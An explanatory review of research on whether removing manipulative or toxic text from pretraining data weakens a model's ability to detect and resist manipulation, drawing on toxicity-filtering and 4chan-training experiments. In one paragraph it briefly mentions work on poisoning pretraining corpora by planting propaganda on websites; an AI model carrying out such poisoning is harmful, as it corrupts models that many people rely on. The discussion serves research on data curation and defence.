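# Does Removing Manipulative Text from Pretraining Data Weaken a Model's Ability to Recognize and Resist Manipulation?

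## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. That text includes propaganda, scam letters, cult recruitment material and hard-sell advertising, which developers can remove before training starts.

Developers might remove manipulative text from pretraining data because a model that has read a lot of it may have learned to manipulate. But a model that has read none may be naive about manipulation, which matters because a model that answers strangers and reads web pages is itself a target.

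Both halves of this dilemma have some evidence behind them, but it is indirect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that extra training on pairs of claims and arguments made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) better at changing attitudes, with a moderate effect size of 0.30. But the training text was persuasive writing in general, and the researchers added it after the model was finished. The fear that filtering makes a model naive comes largely from work on toxic language (insults, hate and threats). In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that the models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at identifying toxicity. A large part of the open question is whether filtering out propaganda would have similar effects.

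### How a filter removes text

Filtering acts on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained in how to behave. Post-training is the set of smaller, later stages that train behavior, such as following instructions or declining certain requests. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, adds a third point of control, the rules and guardrails around a model while it runs.

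Web text already goes through several processing steps before it enters a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists text extraction, language identification, deduplication and quality filtering, and examines whether an adversary can plant text on ordinary websites that gets through all of them. So developers have to deal with propaganda written for people, and possibly with some written for models.

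The crudest filter drops any page that contains a word from a list. This works tolerably for slurs. According to *Position*, it also works for particular facts and events, but removing an abstract concept or a viewpoint takes a trained classifier. Manipulation is an abstract concept, since almost any word can be used to manipulate.

Threshold filtering uses such a classifier to score each document between 0 and 1, then removes every document above a cut-off the developer picks. Longpre and colleagues scored documents with the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on online forum comments to detect toxicity. They tried five cut-offs on C4, a public corpus of web pages. The filter kept 98% of the data at a cut-off of 0.95 and 61% at 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents and so leaves the remaining data more toxic on average.

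The effect of a toxicity cut-off depends on the corpus. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also ran Perspective over C4, and their cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Their 0.2 cut-off kept far more than Longpre and colleagues kept with a laxer cut-off of 0.3. Part of the gap may come from the version of C4, because Longpre and colleagues had restored the pages that the standard version removes using a list of bad words. Toxic pages also tend to be long, so the share of documents kept can differ from the share of text kept.

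The score measures how confident the classifier is that a page is toxic, not how toxic the page is. Welbl and colleagues point out that a page scoring 0.7 need not be more toxic than one scoring 0.5. Lowering the cut-off therefore removes pages the classifier is less sure about, and its uncertainty affects some kinds of text more than others. Words such as "gay" trigger false positives, and the models that Welbl and colleagues trained on filtered text got worse at handling text about marginalized groups, including friendly text.

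A filter for manipulation would need only a different classifier. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained one on fewer than a thousand news articles to detect propaganda, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. A high F1 score means that the classifier catches most of the propaganda and flags little else. How well it would work on the sermons, adverts and forum arguments in a web crawl is unknown.

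### What counts as manipulative

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, play up one of her fears, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most accounts treat such tactics as ways of bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt that one definition can cover them all.

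Bypassing reason is the most useful of these ideas for judging text, provided it also covers tactics that weaken reasoning without skipping it. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would skip Tonya's reasoning altogether. Irving's tactics all weaken her reasoning instead, and a definition that left them out would leave out most of what people call manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they stand up to scrutiny.

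Manipulative text is writing that tries to change beliefs or actions by bypassing the reader's judgment, in this looser sense of "bypass". Propaganda is the organized, public kind. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) identifies it by its persuasive purpose, its sizable audience, the agenda of a particular group behind it, and its faulty reasoning or emotional appeals, but not by falsehood. *Prta* (2020), which describes a tool for spotting propaganda in the news, distinguishes it from disinformation, which is false and meant to harm, whereas propaganda may be true and may even do good. A fact-checker therefore can't do the filter's job, because it would miss propaganda that is true.

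Since whole articles are hard to judge, researchers often mark persuasion techniques instead, meaning named rhetorical devices in particular stretches of text. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bridge toll. Three of the devices might look like this:

- Loaded language, which picks words for their emotional charge: "The council's grubby little raid on your wallet."
- Appeal to fear: "Vote for the toll and half the high street will be boarded up by Christmas."
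- Whataboutism, which answers a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy: "You want to see our accounts? What about the mayor's week in Lisbon?"

A plain opponent of the toll could have written that it would cost a daily commuter £400 a year.

Da San Martino and colleagues defined eighteen techniques. The list has since grown, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty-five, in six groups. Even trained people find the techniques hard to mark. When two pairs of professional annotators first went through the 2019 news corpus, each person working separately, agreement on which passages to mark was only 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other, where 1 is perfect. Mostly, one annotator had missed something the other had caught. In an earlier trial, untrained annotators tended not to see propaganda in texts they agreed with.

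This affects what a filter would remove. Loaded language and name calling make up about half of the marked instances in the 2019 corpus, while the straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's view, appears 15 times among 7,485. Piskorski and colleagues report that their annotators struggled most with techniques that depend on the wider argument, including the straw man, whataboutism and false equivalence. A classifier trained on such labels will probably catch blatant manipulation and miss subtler forms, which would then stay in the pretraining data. It could also remove far too much. In the parliamentary debates they collected, on hotly disputed subjects, about half the sentences contained at least one technique, so a rule that dropped every document containing one would remove much ordinary political debate.

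### Detecting, resisting, producing

"Vulnerable to manipulation" covers several abilities that need separate tests. Suppose a model comparing suppliers for a client reads on a page that every sensible firm has already signed and that hesitating will badly hurt the client. Detection is correctly identifying that the page uses pressure in place of reasons. Resistance is finishing the comparison anyway and recommending the best supplier. Production is writing such a page itself, whether on request or unprompted.

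Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. Someone who is being nagged or guilt-tripped will almost certainly notice, but may still give in. A model that never changed its answer would withstand every manipulator without recognizing one. It would also withstand good arguments, so resistance has to mean keeping a *well-founded* answer. The classifier that Jose and colleagues built can only detect manipulation; it cannot be persuaded of anything and does not generate text.

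Production comes apart from the other two just as easily. Jose and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for propaganda, and their classifier judged 99% of the resulting articles to be propaganda. They then trained another model, Llama 3.1, to prefer plainer versions, and it wrote much less of the stuff. They didn't test whether it had become any better or worse at spotting propaganda or at standing up to it. Even within production, frequency and skill differ. Akbulut and colleagues ran studies with 10,101 participants and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict whether it changed people's minds. (Their subjects were people, so the study leaves open how easily a model gives way.)

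### Use and description

Here is an invented leaflet:

"The millers sit on mountains of grain while your children go hungry. Only the League will break open the barns."

And here is an invented lesson about it:

"That winter the League's leaflets claimed that the millers sat on mountains of grain while children went hungry, but the harvest had failed. The leaflets offered a villain and a single rescuer, and no figures."

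The leaflet *uses* manipulation and the lesson *describes* it, but they share most of their striking words, so a careless filter would remove both. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem with replies that quote a hateful or false claim in order to rebut it. GPT-4, now an old model, misclassified 20% of the rebuttals of hate as hateful and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, the classifier in the toxicity filters above, also flagged 20% of the rebuttals of hate as hateful. Current models may do better, but training labels can contain the same confusion. In some of the examples that Da San Martino and colleagues print from their corpus, the labeled technique is inside quotation marks, in an article reporting what somebody tweeted.

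Removing manipulative text can mean two different things. A broad filter removes both manipulative text, such as a propaganda leaflet, and text that explains manipulation, such as a history lesson about the leaflet. A narrow filter removes only the manipulative text and leaves the work of historians and fact-checkers, along with consumer advice, from which a model might learn quite well what a scam looks like. The worry that filtering will leave a model naive is much more plausible for the broad filter. How well descriptions of manipulation can substitute for examples of it is an empirical question.

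### Sharper, or only more suspicious

Suppose someone does compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and the filtered model catches fewer manipulative texts. It may have lost the ability to tell manipulative texts from honest ones, or it may just say "manipulative" less readily. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, keeps the two apart with a pair of rates. The hit rate H is the share of manipulative texts that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of honest texts that it flags. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set it out for language models, sensitivity is

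d' = z(H) − z(FA)

and the criterion, or readiness to say yes, is

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A higher d' means better separation, and a lower c means the judge flags more readily.

| | Flags of manipulative texts (H) | Flags of honest texts (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.7 | 0 |
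| Second judge | 95% | 48% | 1.64 − (−0.05) ≈ 1.7 | −0.8 |

The two judges distinguish manipulative from honest texts about equally well, but the second is more suspicious, so it would score higher on a test made up only of manipulative texts, 95 to 80. Where manipulation is rare, that suspicion produces many more false alarms than extra catches. Among 1,000 pages of which 10 are manipulative, the first judge catches 8 and wrongly flags 198, while the second catches one or two more and wrongly flags about 475.

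Real models differ in this way. Dong and colleagues describe two models that were about equally good at recognizing when a task calls for an outside tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

The criterion is also much easier to shift than d'. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was AI-written after being told what share of the texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the models were not giving nearly every text the same answer, but it reliably moved d' in only 3. If filtering lowered only a model's suspicion, a sentence in the prompt might restore it, but a loss of d' would be more serious.

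Psychologists have run into the same problem with people. The online game *Bad News* has players spread misinformation, on the theory that a weak dose protects them like a vaccine. Early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis in which, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of all headlines and no better at telling true from false. One of the two exceptions had used true headlines so familiar that the comparison was unfair. Seabrooke and colleagues reran the other with 150 people, balancing which headlines appeared before and after the game, and found no improvement. When a test counts only responses to fake headlines, general scepticism can look like a better ability to recognize manipulation.

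No published experiment seems to have removed manipulative text from a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on detection or resistance, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Some studies filter out toxic text or add it, and some train models only on safe text or without a whole subject. Others train models on propaganda, partisan writing or abusive writing. There are also tests of whether existing models detect manipulation and whether they resist it, and attempts to use later training or prompting to restore what a filter removed.

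## Filtering toxic text and the ability to detect toxicity

The closest experiment to the missing one on manipulation is a study of toxicity by Longpre and colleagues. They pretrained 28 models on different versions of the training text, several of which were made with increasingly strict toxicity filters. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites only this study for the claim that filtering out toxic text weakens a model's ability to identify it.

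### How the experiment worked

The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. Longpre and colleagues started from one of two public corpora: C4, a single crawl of the web, or the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including a web crawl, books, research papers, court documents and computer code. They filtered each corpus at each of the five Perspective cut-offs and trained one model on each result. On C4 they also ran the inverse filter, which dropped the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. They filtered both corpora with a list of obscenities as well.

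To test detection, they fine-tuned each model (trained it briefly on labeled examples) and scored it on examples it had not seen. They did this separately for three datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies without stating, and Toxigen covers subtle hostility toward minority groups. DynaHate collects hate speech in successive rounds of examples designed to make classifiers err. They used the test sets from DynaHate's third and fourth rounds, which makes four tests in all.

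Their measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Because the AUC covers every possible cut-off, it measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless text, and it would not fall if the model had only become less ready to say "toxic".

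The researchers measured toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. The models continued each prompt 25 times, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective. They added a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the same corpus without the filter.

| Filter | C4 kept | C4: detection | C4: toxic generation | Pile kept | Pile: detection | Pile: toxic generation |
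|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | not run | | |
| Cut-off 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | 99% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | 97% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | 91% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
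| Word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% | 71% | −1.6% | −28.0% |

### How large the loss is

Each detection figure is the average of four relative changes, one per test. With the 0.3 cut-off on C4, the AUC fell from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, from 89.0 to 82.1 on round 3 of DynaHate, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on round 4. These are relative losses of 2.0%, 1.0%, 7.8% and 10.2%, which average 5.2%. The two DynaHate rounds account for about 86% of the total.

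The headline number obscures the difference between one large loss and two small ones. It also understates the large one, because the useful range of AUC runs only from 50, which is chance, to 100. On round 4, the unfiltered model rated the harmless text as more toxic than the toxic one in about 16% of pairs, and the filtered model did so in about 24%. If the scores follow the bell curves of equal width that signal detection theory assumes, d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.0. A moderator who accepts false alarms on 20% of harmless posts would then catch 56% of hateful posts with the filtered model, compared with 72% with the unfiltered one. On Social Bias Frames, the same calculation gives a drop from 86% to 82%.

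Toxigen consists of subtle material and its score barely moved, so the results don't show that filtering weakens a model's ability to detect subtle abuse but not crude abuse. DynaHate may differ from the other tests because of how its examples were created, or because they contain some kind of language that filtering removed from C4. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

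The table also shows that most of the loss in detection came from tightening the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. Going from no filter to 0.5 removed a quarter of C4, including nearly everything that Perspective considered more likely toxic than not, and lowered detection by 1.8%. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another 15% of the corpus and lowered detection by a further 3.4 points. Perspective had rated the documents removed in this second step as probably not toxic. They must have included a lot of borderline text, such as heated arguments, swearing among friends, fiction, and discussions of abuse. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at handling text about marginalized groups, and a model that has read little ordinary talk about a group may well find it harder to tell hostile talk from the rest. Longpre and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a good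 part of the loss at the strictest setting comes from the filter's breadth, and a narrow filter would avoid it.

On the Pile, the same step from 0.5 to 0.3 removed even more text, about 21% of the corpus, but lowered performance by only 1.1 points. For the effect of removing 40% of a corpus, 2.7% is as good an estimate as the C4 figure of 5.2%, though people are likely to remember the C4 figure.

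### Less text, or less toxic text

A filter that removes two-fifths of a corpus also removes a lot of text that isn't toxic, and a model trained on a smaller corpus might get worse at everything, including detecting toxicity. The amount of training probably did not change, since Longpre and colleagues list 88,064 training steps for all their large models. A filtered model therefore apparently went over a smaller and less varied collection more often.

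Their quality filters are the best evidence that the amount of text kept is not the whole cause. These used a different classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles sources such as Wikipedia and books, and removed the pages that resembled them least. The strictest version kept only 46% of C4, and detection *rose* by 1.8%. (The caption above those results claims that quality filtering lowered detection. The numbers under it go up, and so does the account in the main text.) Three of the C4 models saw about the same amount of text and ended up in different places:

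- The model without the lowest-quality text, trained on 73% of C4, gained 1.2%.
- The model without the highest-quality text, also trained on 73%, lost 0.9%.
- The model without the most toxic text, trained on 76%, lost 1.8%.

Removing whole sources from the Pile gives the same result. The three removals that hurt toxicity detection most also reduced toxic generation most. Removing books, 7% of the Pile, lowered detection by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, as well as one of the best written. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts and also 7% of the Pile, lowered detection by 1.5% and toxic generation by 5.2%. Removing the general web crawl, 27% of the Pile, lowered them by 1.9% and 2.1%. Removing code and mathematics left detection almost unchanged (+0.2%), although they make up 19%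 of the Pile.

Still, these comparisons don't rule out another explanation, which is that filtered models may be slightly worse language models in general, and therefore worse at detecting hate speech. The removals that hurt detection also hurt question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Removing the web crawl lowered question-answering scores by 4.8% and removing books lowered them by 2.7%, while removing code made almost no difference. Across the nine removals, the changes in detection and in question answering have a correlation of about 0.9. The toxicity filters on C4 show the same pattern, since the 0.3 cut-off lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average and the inverse filter raised them by 1.7%. A general decline probably can't explain all of the large loss on DynaHate, but it could explain much of the rest of the loss in detection.

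Toxicity filtering does not always weaken a model's general performance. *Dolma* (2024) compared a lenient and a strict filter on web text by training models of about 1.2 billion parameters on the results. The strict filter removed 29% to 35% of the text, against 5.5% to 7.3% for the lenient one, and the models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better. The tests covered general skills such as common-sense reasoning but not hate speech detection, so they do not show whether that ability suffers even when general performance improves.

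### One run per setting

Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, and they say the expense of pretraining ruled out the repeated runs that are usual in smaller experiments. This matters because many of the effects in the table are small, and a model trained twice on the same text will not score exactly the same.

Their own results give an idea of how much the scores vary. The unfiltered C4 model appears twice, once as the baseline for the toxicity filters and once for the quality filters. On Social Bias Frames it scores 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other, and on round 3 of DynaHate 89.0 and 87.4. Whatever the cause, a change of a point or two on a single test means very little. For example, the inverse filter's two-point gain on Social Bias Frames shrinks to 0.1 against the other baseline.

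The averages hold up much better because each baseline scores higher than the other on some tests. Measured against the other baseline, the 5.2% loss becomes 5.1%, the 1.8% loss at a cut-off of 0.5 becomes 1.6%, and the inverse filter's 1.4% gain becomes 1.5%. The order of the results is even more convincing. Detection scores fell with each stricter cut-off on both C4 and the Pile, and random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce that order across five models twice. So the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the size of any one entry is not. That includes the 5.2% loss, which comes from a single model with an unusually bad score on DynaHate.

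### After task training

All of these detection scores come from models that were each fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, with 128 labeled examples per step, on the same dataset they were then tested on. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models remained after this fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot easily erase the effects of pretraining choices. This is the most discouraging part of the result for a developer who hopes to filter first and teach detection afterward.

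But the same scores can also be read more optimistically. The most heavily filtered C4 model still reached 90.2 on Toxigen and 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, less than two points below the unfiltered model, even though filtering had removed two-fifths of its corpus. On those two datasets, fine-tuning made up for nearly all of what pretraining had left out, but it did not on DynaHate, which has adversarial examples.

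Fine-tuning also makes the experiment less like everyday use. Most people who ask a language model whether a message is abusive give it no labeled examples. Without that second chance to learn, a filtered model might fall much further behind an unfiltered one, or the gap might stay about the same. Longpre and colleagues suspected that results in the two settings were strongly correlated but didn't test this, because models of 1.5 billion parameters perform poorly without fine-tuning. They also didn't repeat the toxicity experiments at a larger scale, so it is an open question whether a model a hundred times bigger would learn enough to recognize toxicity from the toxic text that a filter misses.

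### What the filter buys

Developers filter toxic text to keep models from writing it, and filtering C4 at a cut-off of 0.3 reduced toxic generation by 52%. A much milder cut-off of 0.7 kept 86% of the text and still reduced toxic generation by 24%, while detection fell by 1.6%.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a rate of toxic output can fall to zero while an AUC has a practical floor of 50. In the generation test, Perspective was also used both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' outputs, which makes the filter look more effective than it would if a different classifier had done the scoring.

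Even the strictest filter left plenty of toxic text in the training data, as the models' outputs show. Given 25 attempts at continuing each toxic prompt, the model trained on unfiltered C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 85% of prompts, and the most filtered model did so for 55%. For harmless prompts, the figures were 42% and 20%. Longpre and colleagues therefore compared models trained on a lot of toxic text with models trained on less. Training on none could weaken toxicity detection more than any filter they tested.

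The toxicity filters showed a trade-off, since they reduced both toxic generation and the ability to detect toxicity at nearly every step. Quality filtering raised both, but the two did not always move together. The inverse quality filter, which removed the best-written pages, lowered detection by 0.9% while raising toxic generation by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues offered no explanation except that a single quality score cannot capture what matters in the data.

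They nevertheless advised developers to use pretraining to build up the ability to identify toxicity, since other methods, such as instruction tuning, can reduce toxic output later. They also advised anyone whose main concern is toxic material to apply an inverse filter. It is reasonable to leave toxic output to later training if that training actually reduces it. The case for inverse filters is weaker. It rests on a gain of 1.4% in one run, which came with 16% more toxic generation, and the strictest quality filter gained slightly more with a smaller rise. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added toxic text instead of removing it, and their results also suggest that toxic text helps detection.

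The advice also omits a way around the trade-off. A company moderating a forum can use a model trained on unfiltered text to detect toxicity and a model trained on filtered text to write. This helps much less when a single model has to read strangers' messages and decide how to respond, which is the situation that makes manipulation a concern.

### Why some developers left toxic text in

Several developers have said publicly that they kept toxic text in their training data, and some wanted their models to be able to detect it. The best-known example is *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta's researchers wrote that they had not filtered their datasets further, partly to keep the model usable for a wider range of tasks, such as hate speech classification. They also did so because heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data, and because they expected a model that had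 seen toxic text to need fewer examples during safety training.

Meta's account is closer to a statement of belief than to evidence that filtering damages detection, though it is often taken as evidence. The researchers reported no comparison with a filtered version of Llama 2. They wrote, without giving figures, that models trained on less aggressively filtered data had needed fewer examples for safety training, but this concerns later training, not detection. They also speculated that light filtering might be why Llama 2 did no better than other models on measures of toxicity. After pretraining alone, the largest version wrote toxic text in 24.6% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 21.8% for the largest version of the first Llama.

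Meta also estimated how much toxic text the Llama 2 corpus contained, and its classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as more likely toxic than not. Perspective, at the same nominal cut-off of 0.5, flagged 24% of C4. The corpora, classifiers and scoring methods all differ (Meta averaged the scores of single lines, which dilutes one toxic paragraph in a long page). But the hundredfold gap means that "we filtered out toxic text" can describe removing very different amounts of a corpus. A filter that removed 0.2% would take out a tenth as much as the lightest one that Longpre and colleagues tried, which removed 2% of C4 and produced a detection loss too small to tell from noise.

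Unlike the models Longpre and colleagues studied, OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, was large and was tested by prompting. Reddit was one of its main sources of training text. *OPT* (2022) compared its ability to identify racist or sexist comments with that of Davinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. OPT-175B scored higher in every setting, with an F1 of 0.71 against 0.62 when each model saw one worked example. It was also more likely to write toxic text. Its developers suspected that unmoderated social media discussions had made the model more familiar with toxic language, and so better at detecting it and more prone to producing it.

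That result fits the trade-off, but the comparison is weak. Davinci sat behind a commercial interface that may have added safety controls, as OPT's developers pointed out. Its score also fell from 0.63 with no examples to 0.35 with several, which is odd because examples should help. The source of the test comments is another problem. According to *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), whose procedure OPT's developers followed, the comments came from YouTube and a public archive of Reddit. OPT had trained on Reddit posts from the same archive, so it may have been familiar with how Redditors write, or even have trained on some of the test comments, without being any better at recognizing hate speech in general.

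*GLM-130B* (2022) reports that its Chinese-English model beat both models on the same test, and gives a similar explanation. It credits text from online forums and social media, naming the Hacker News, Stack Exchange and web crawl portions of its training data, but adds that instruction training may also have helped. Longpre and colleagues removed all three of these sources from the Pile, the web crawl on its own and the other two as parts of larger groups. Detection changed by +0.1% without the group containing Hacker News, +0.2% without the group containing Stack Exchange, and −1.9% without the web crawl. At least in a small model, removing the forums made no visible difference to detection, but removing the web crawl weakened it.

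Developers also filter lightly for reasons unrelated to detection. OPT's developers did not apply known methods of reducing toxicity because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. *Dolma*'s developers chose the lenient filter, even though the strict one gave better models, because they needed enough text to reach their target size. *What Are They Filtering Out?* supports Meta's concern about erasing groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web pages that mention identifiable people. A common list of bad words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Perspective removed only about 0.1% of the sentences about each group, so the harm depends heavily on which filter developers choose.

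Meta changed its approach with its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters that remove websites likely to contain unsafe content, domains ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards, and known adult sites. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Llama 3 among the models whose developers detect toxic text without removing it, which does not match this description. Filtering by website is very broad because it removes everything on a banned site, including replies from people who argued against the harmful content.

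Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports did not mention filtering out harmful text. Newer reports that do mention it often describe it in only a sentence or two. So if one company's model is better than another's at spotting abuse, outsiders usually can't tell whether the pretraining text contributed to the difference.

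## Adding toxic text and the ease of later detoxification

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to keep toxic text in pretraining data and reduce toxic output afterward, but they did not test the second step. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, four Harvard researchers tested both steps by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, to the training data and then applying several standard methods for reducing toxicity. Models trained on some 4chan data started out more toxic than a model trained on none, but in most comparisons they were less toxic after the same treatment.

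If manipulation works the same way as toxicity, filtering could both weaken the model's ability to detect manipulation and make its own manipulative habits harder to correct.

The Harvard researchers built on findings that later training mostly bypasses a model's mechanisms for toxic text and leaves them in place. They reasoned that if later training can't remove what a model knows about toxicity, pretraining might as well teach the concept thoroughly, so that developers can find it inside the model and reduce its influence.

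### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

At each step of its computation, a model represents text as a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "this is in French" or "this is an insult", as a direction in the space of those numbers. The further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If all the directions were at right angles, a developer could read or change one feature without affecting the others. But a space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles, and a language model has to represent many more features than that. So some of the directions overlap, and the features interfere with each other a little. Researchers call this superposition.

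*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions for five features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

A model can pack rare features together with little interference because they seldom occur at the same time. If two unrelated features each appear in one text in a hundred, both appear in only one text in ten thousand. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the general rule that the chance of such a collision falls with the square of the features' frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a common feature collides in many more examples, so the same overlap does more harm. Training should therefore give common features more room and crowd the rare ones. In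 a corpus with little toxic text, toxicity would be one of the crowded features, and a developer who pushed the model away from it would also affect the features that shared its space.

### The toy experiment

The Harvard researchers first tested this on a toy language model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own way. The model therefore had to fit twelve features (three sources times four sequences) into four dimensions. They made one source rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each version of the data.

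They measured how well a feature stood apart by its entanglement. If each feature direction v has length 1, the overlap between two features is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the two lie on the same line. A feature's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The absolute value matters because two features pointing in opposite directions are fully entangled, since strengthening one weakens the other.

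Geometry sets a floor on this. For N directions in M dimensions, the squares of all N × N overlaps add up to at least N²/M. N of these are overlaps of a direction with itself, each equal to 1. That leaves at least N²/M − N to spread over the N(N − 1) overlaps between different directions, so the average squared overlap is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest overlap can't be below the square root of that average. With N = 12 and M = 4:

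√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Entanglement reaches this minimum only when the directions are evenly spread, and the trained models were far above it. Their common features had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The rare source's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward that level as the researchers added more data from that source.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a real model. Olmo-1B, the model in the main experiment, has 1,024 dimensions, so the floor is at most 1/√1024, or about 0.03, however many features the model has. Its features therefore need not overlap nearly as much as they would in four dimensions. The researchers also did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, and its number of features is unknown.

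Better evidence that frequency matters in full-sized models comes from research on facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appeared together in the training text. They then tested how well one simple linear rule could reproduce the model's recall of that kind of fact. How well the rule worked correlated with how often the pairs appeared (0.82). The rule worked reliably above about 1,000 joint appearances in a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 in one with 6 billion, and 4,000 in one with 1 billion. Larger models may need less exposure, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to show this.

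They also found that a model can know something without representing it in a clearly linear way. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the linear rule worked 44% of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five worked examples. By analogy, a model without a clear linear direction for toxicity might still recognize toxic text quite well but be hard to correct by changing its activations.

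### Training on 4chan

In the main experiment, the researchers trained every model on the same C4 text and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained two models at each percentage, from different random starting points.

Unlike the filtered models in the previous section, these models were trained without removing any ordinary text, but those with more 4chan data were trained on more text in total. To check whether the extra text made them more capable, the researchers compared models at the same number of training tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these are weak models, and 4chan data made little difference to their general knowledge.

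The researchers describe C4 as clean, but the filters in the previous section found a good deal of toxic text in it, so even the 0% model was trained on some.

Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose, up to 25%. The researchers showed each model four worked examples before asking it whether a Toxigen text was toxic, yes or no, so the benefit of exposure appeared without the fine-tuning that Longpre and colleagues relied on. But the researchers did not report hits and false alarms separately, so some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to answer yes.

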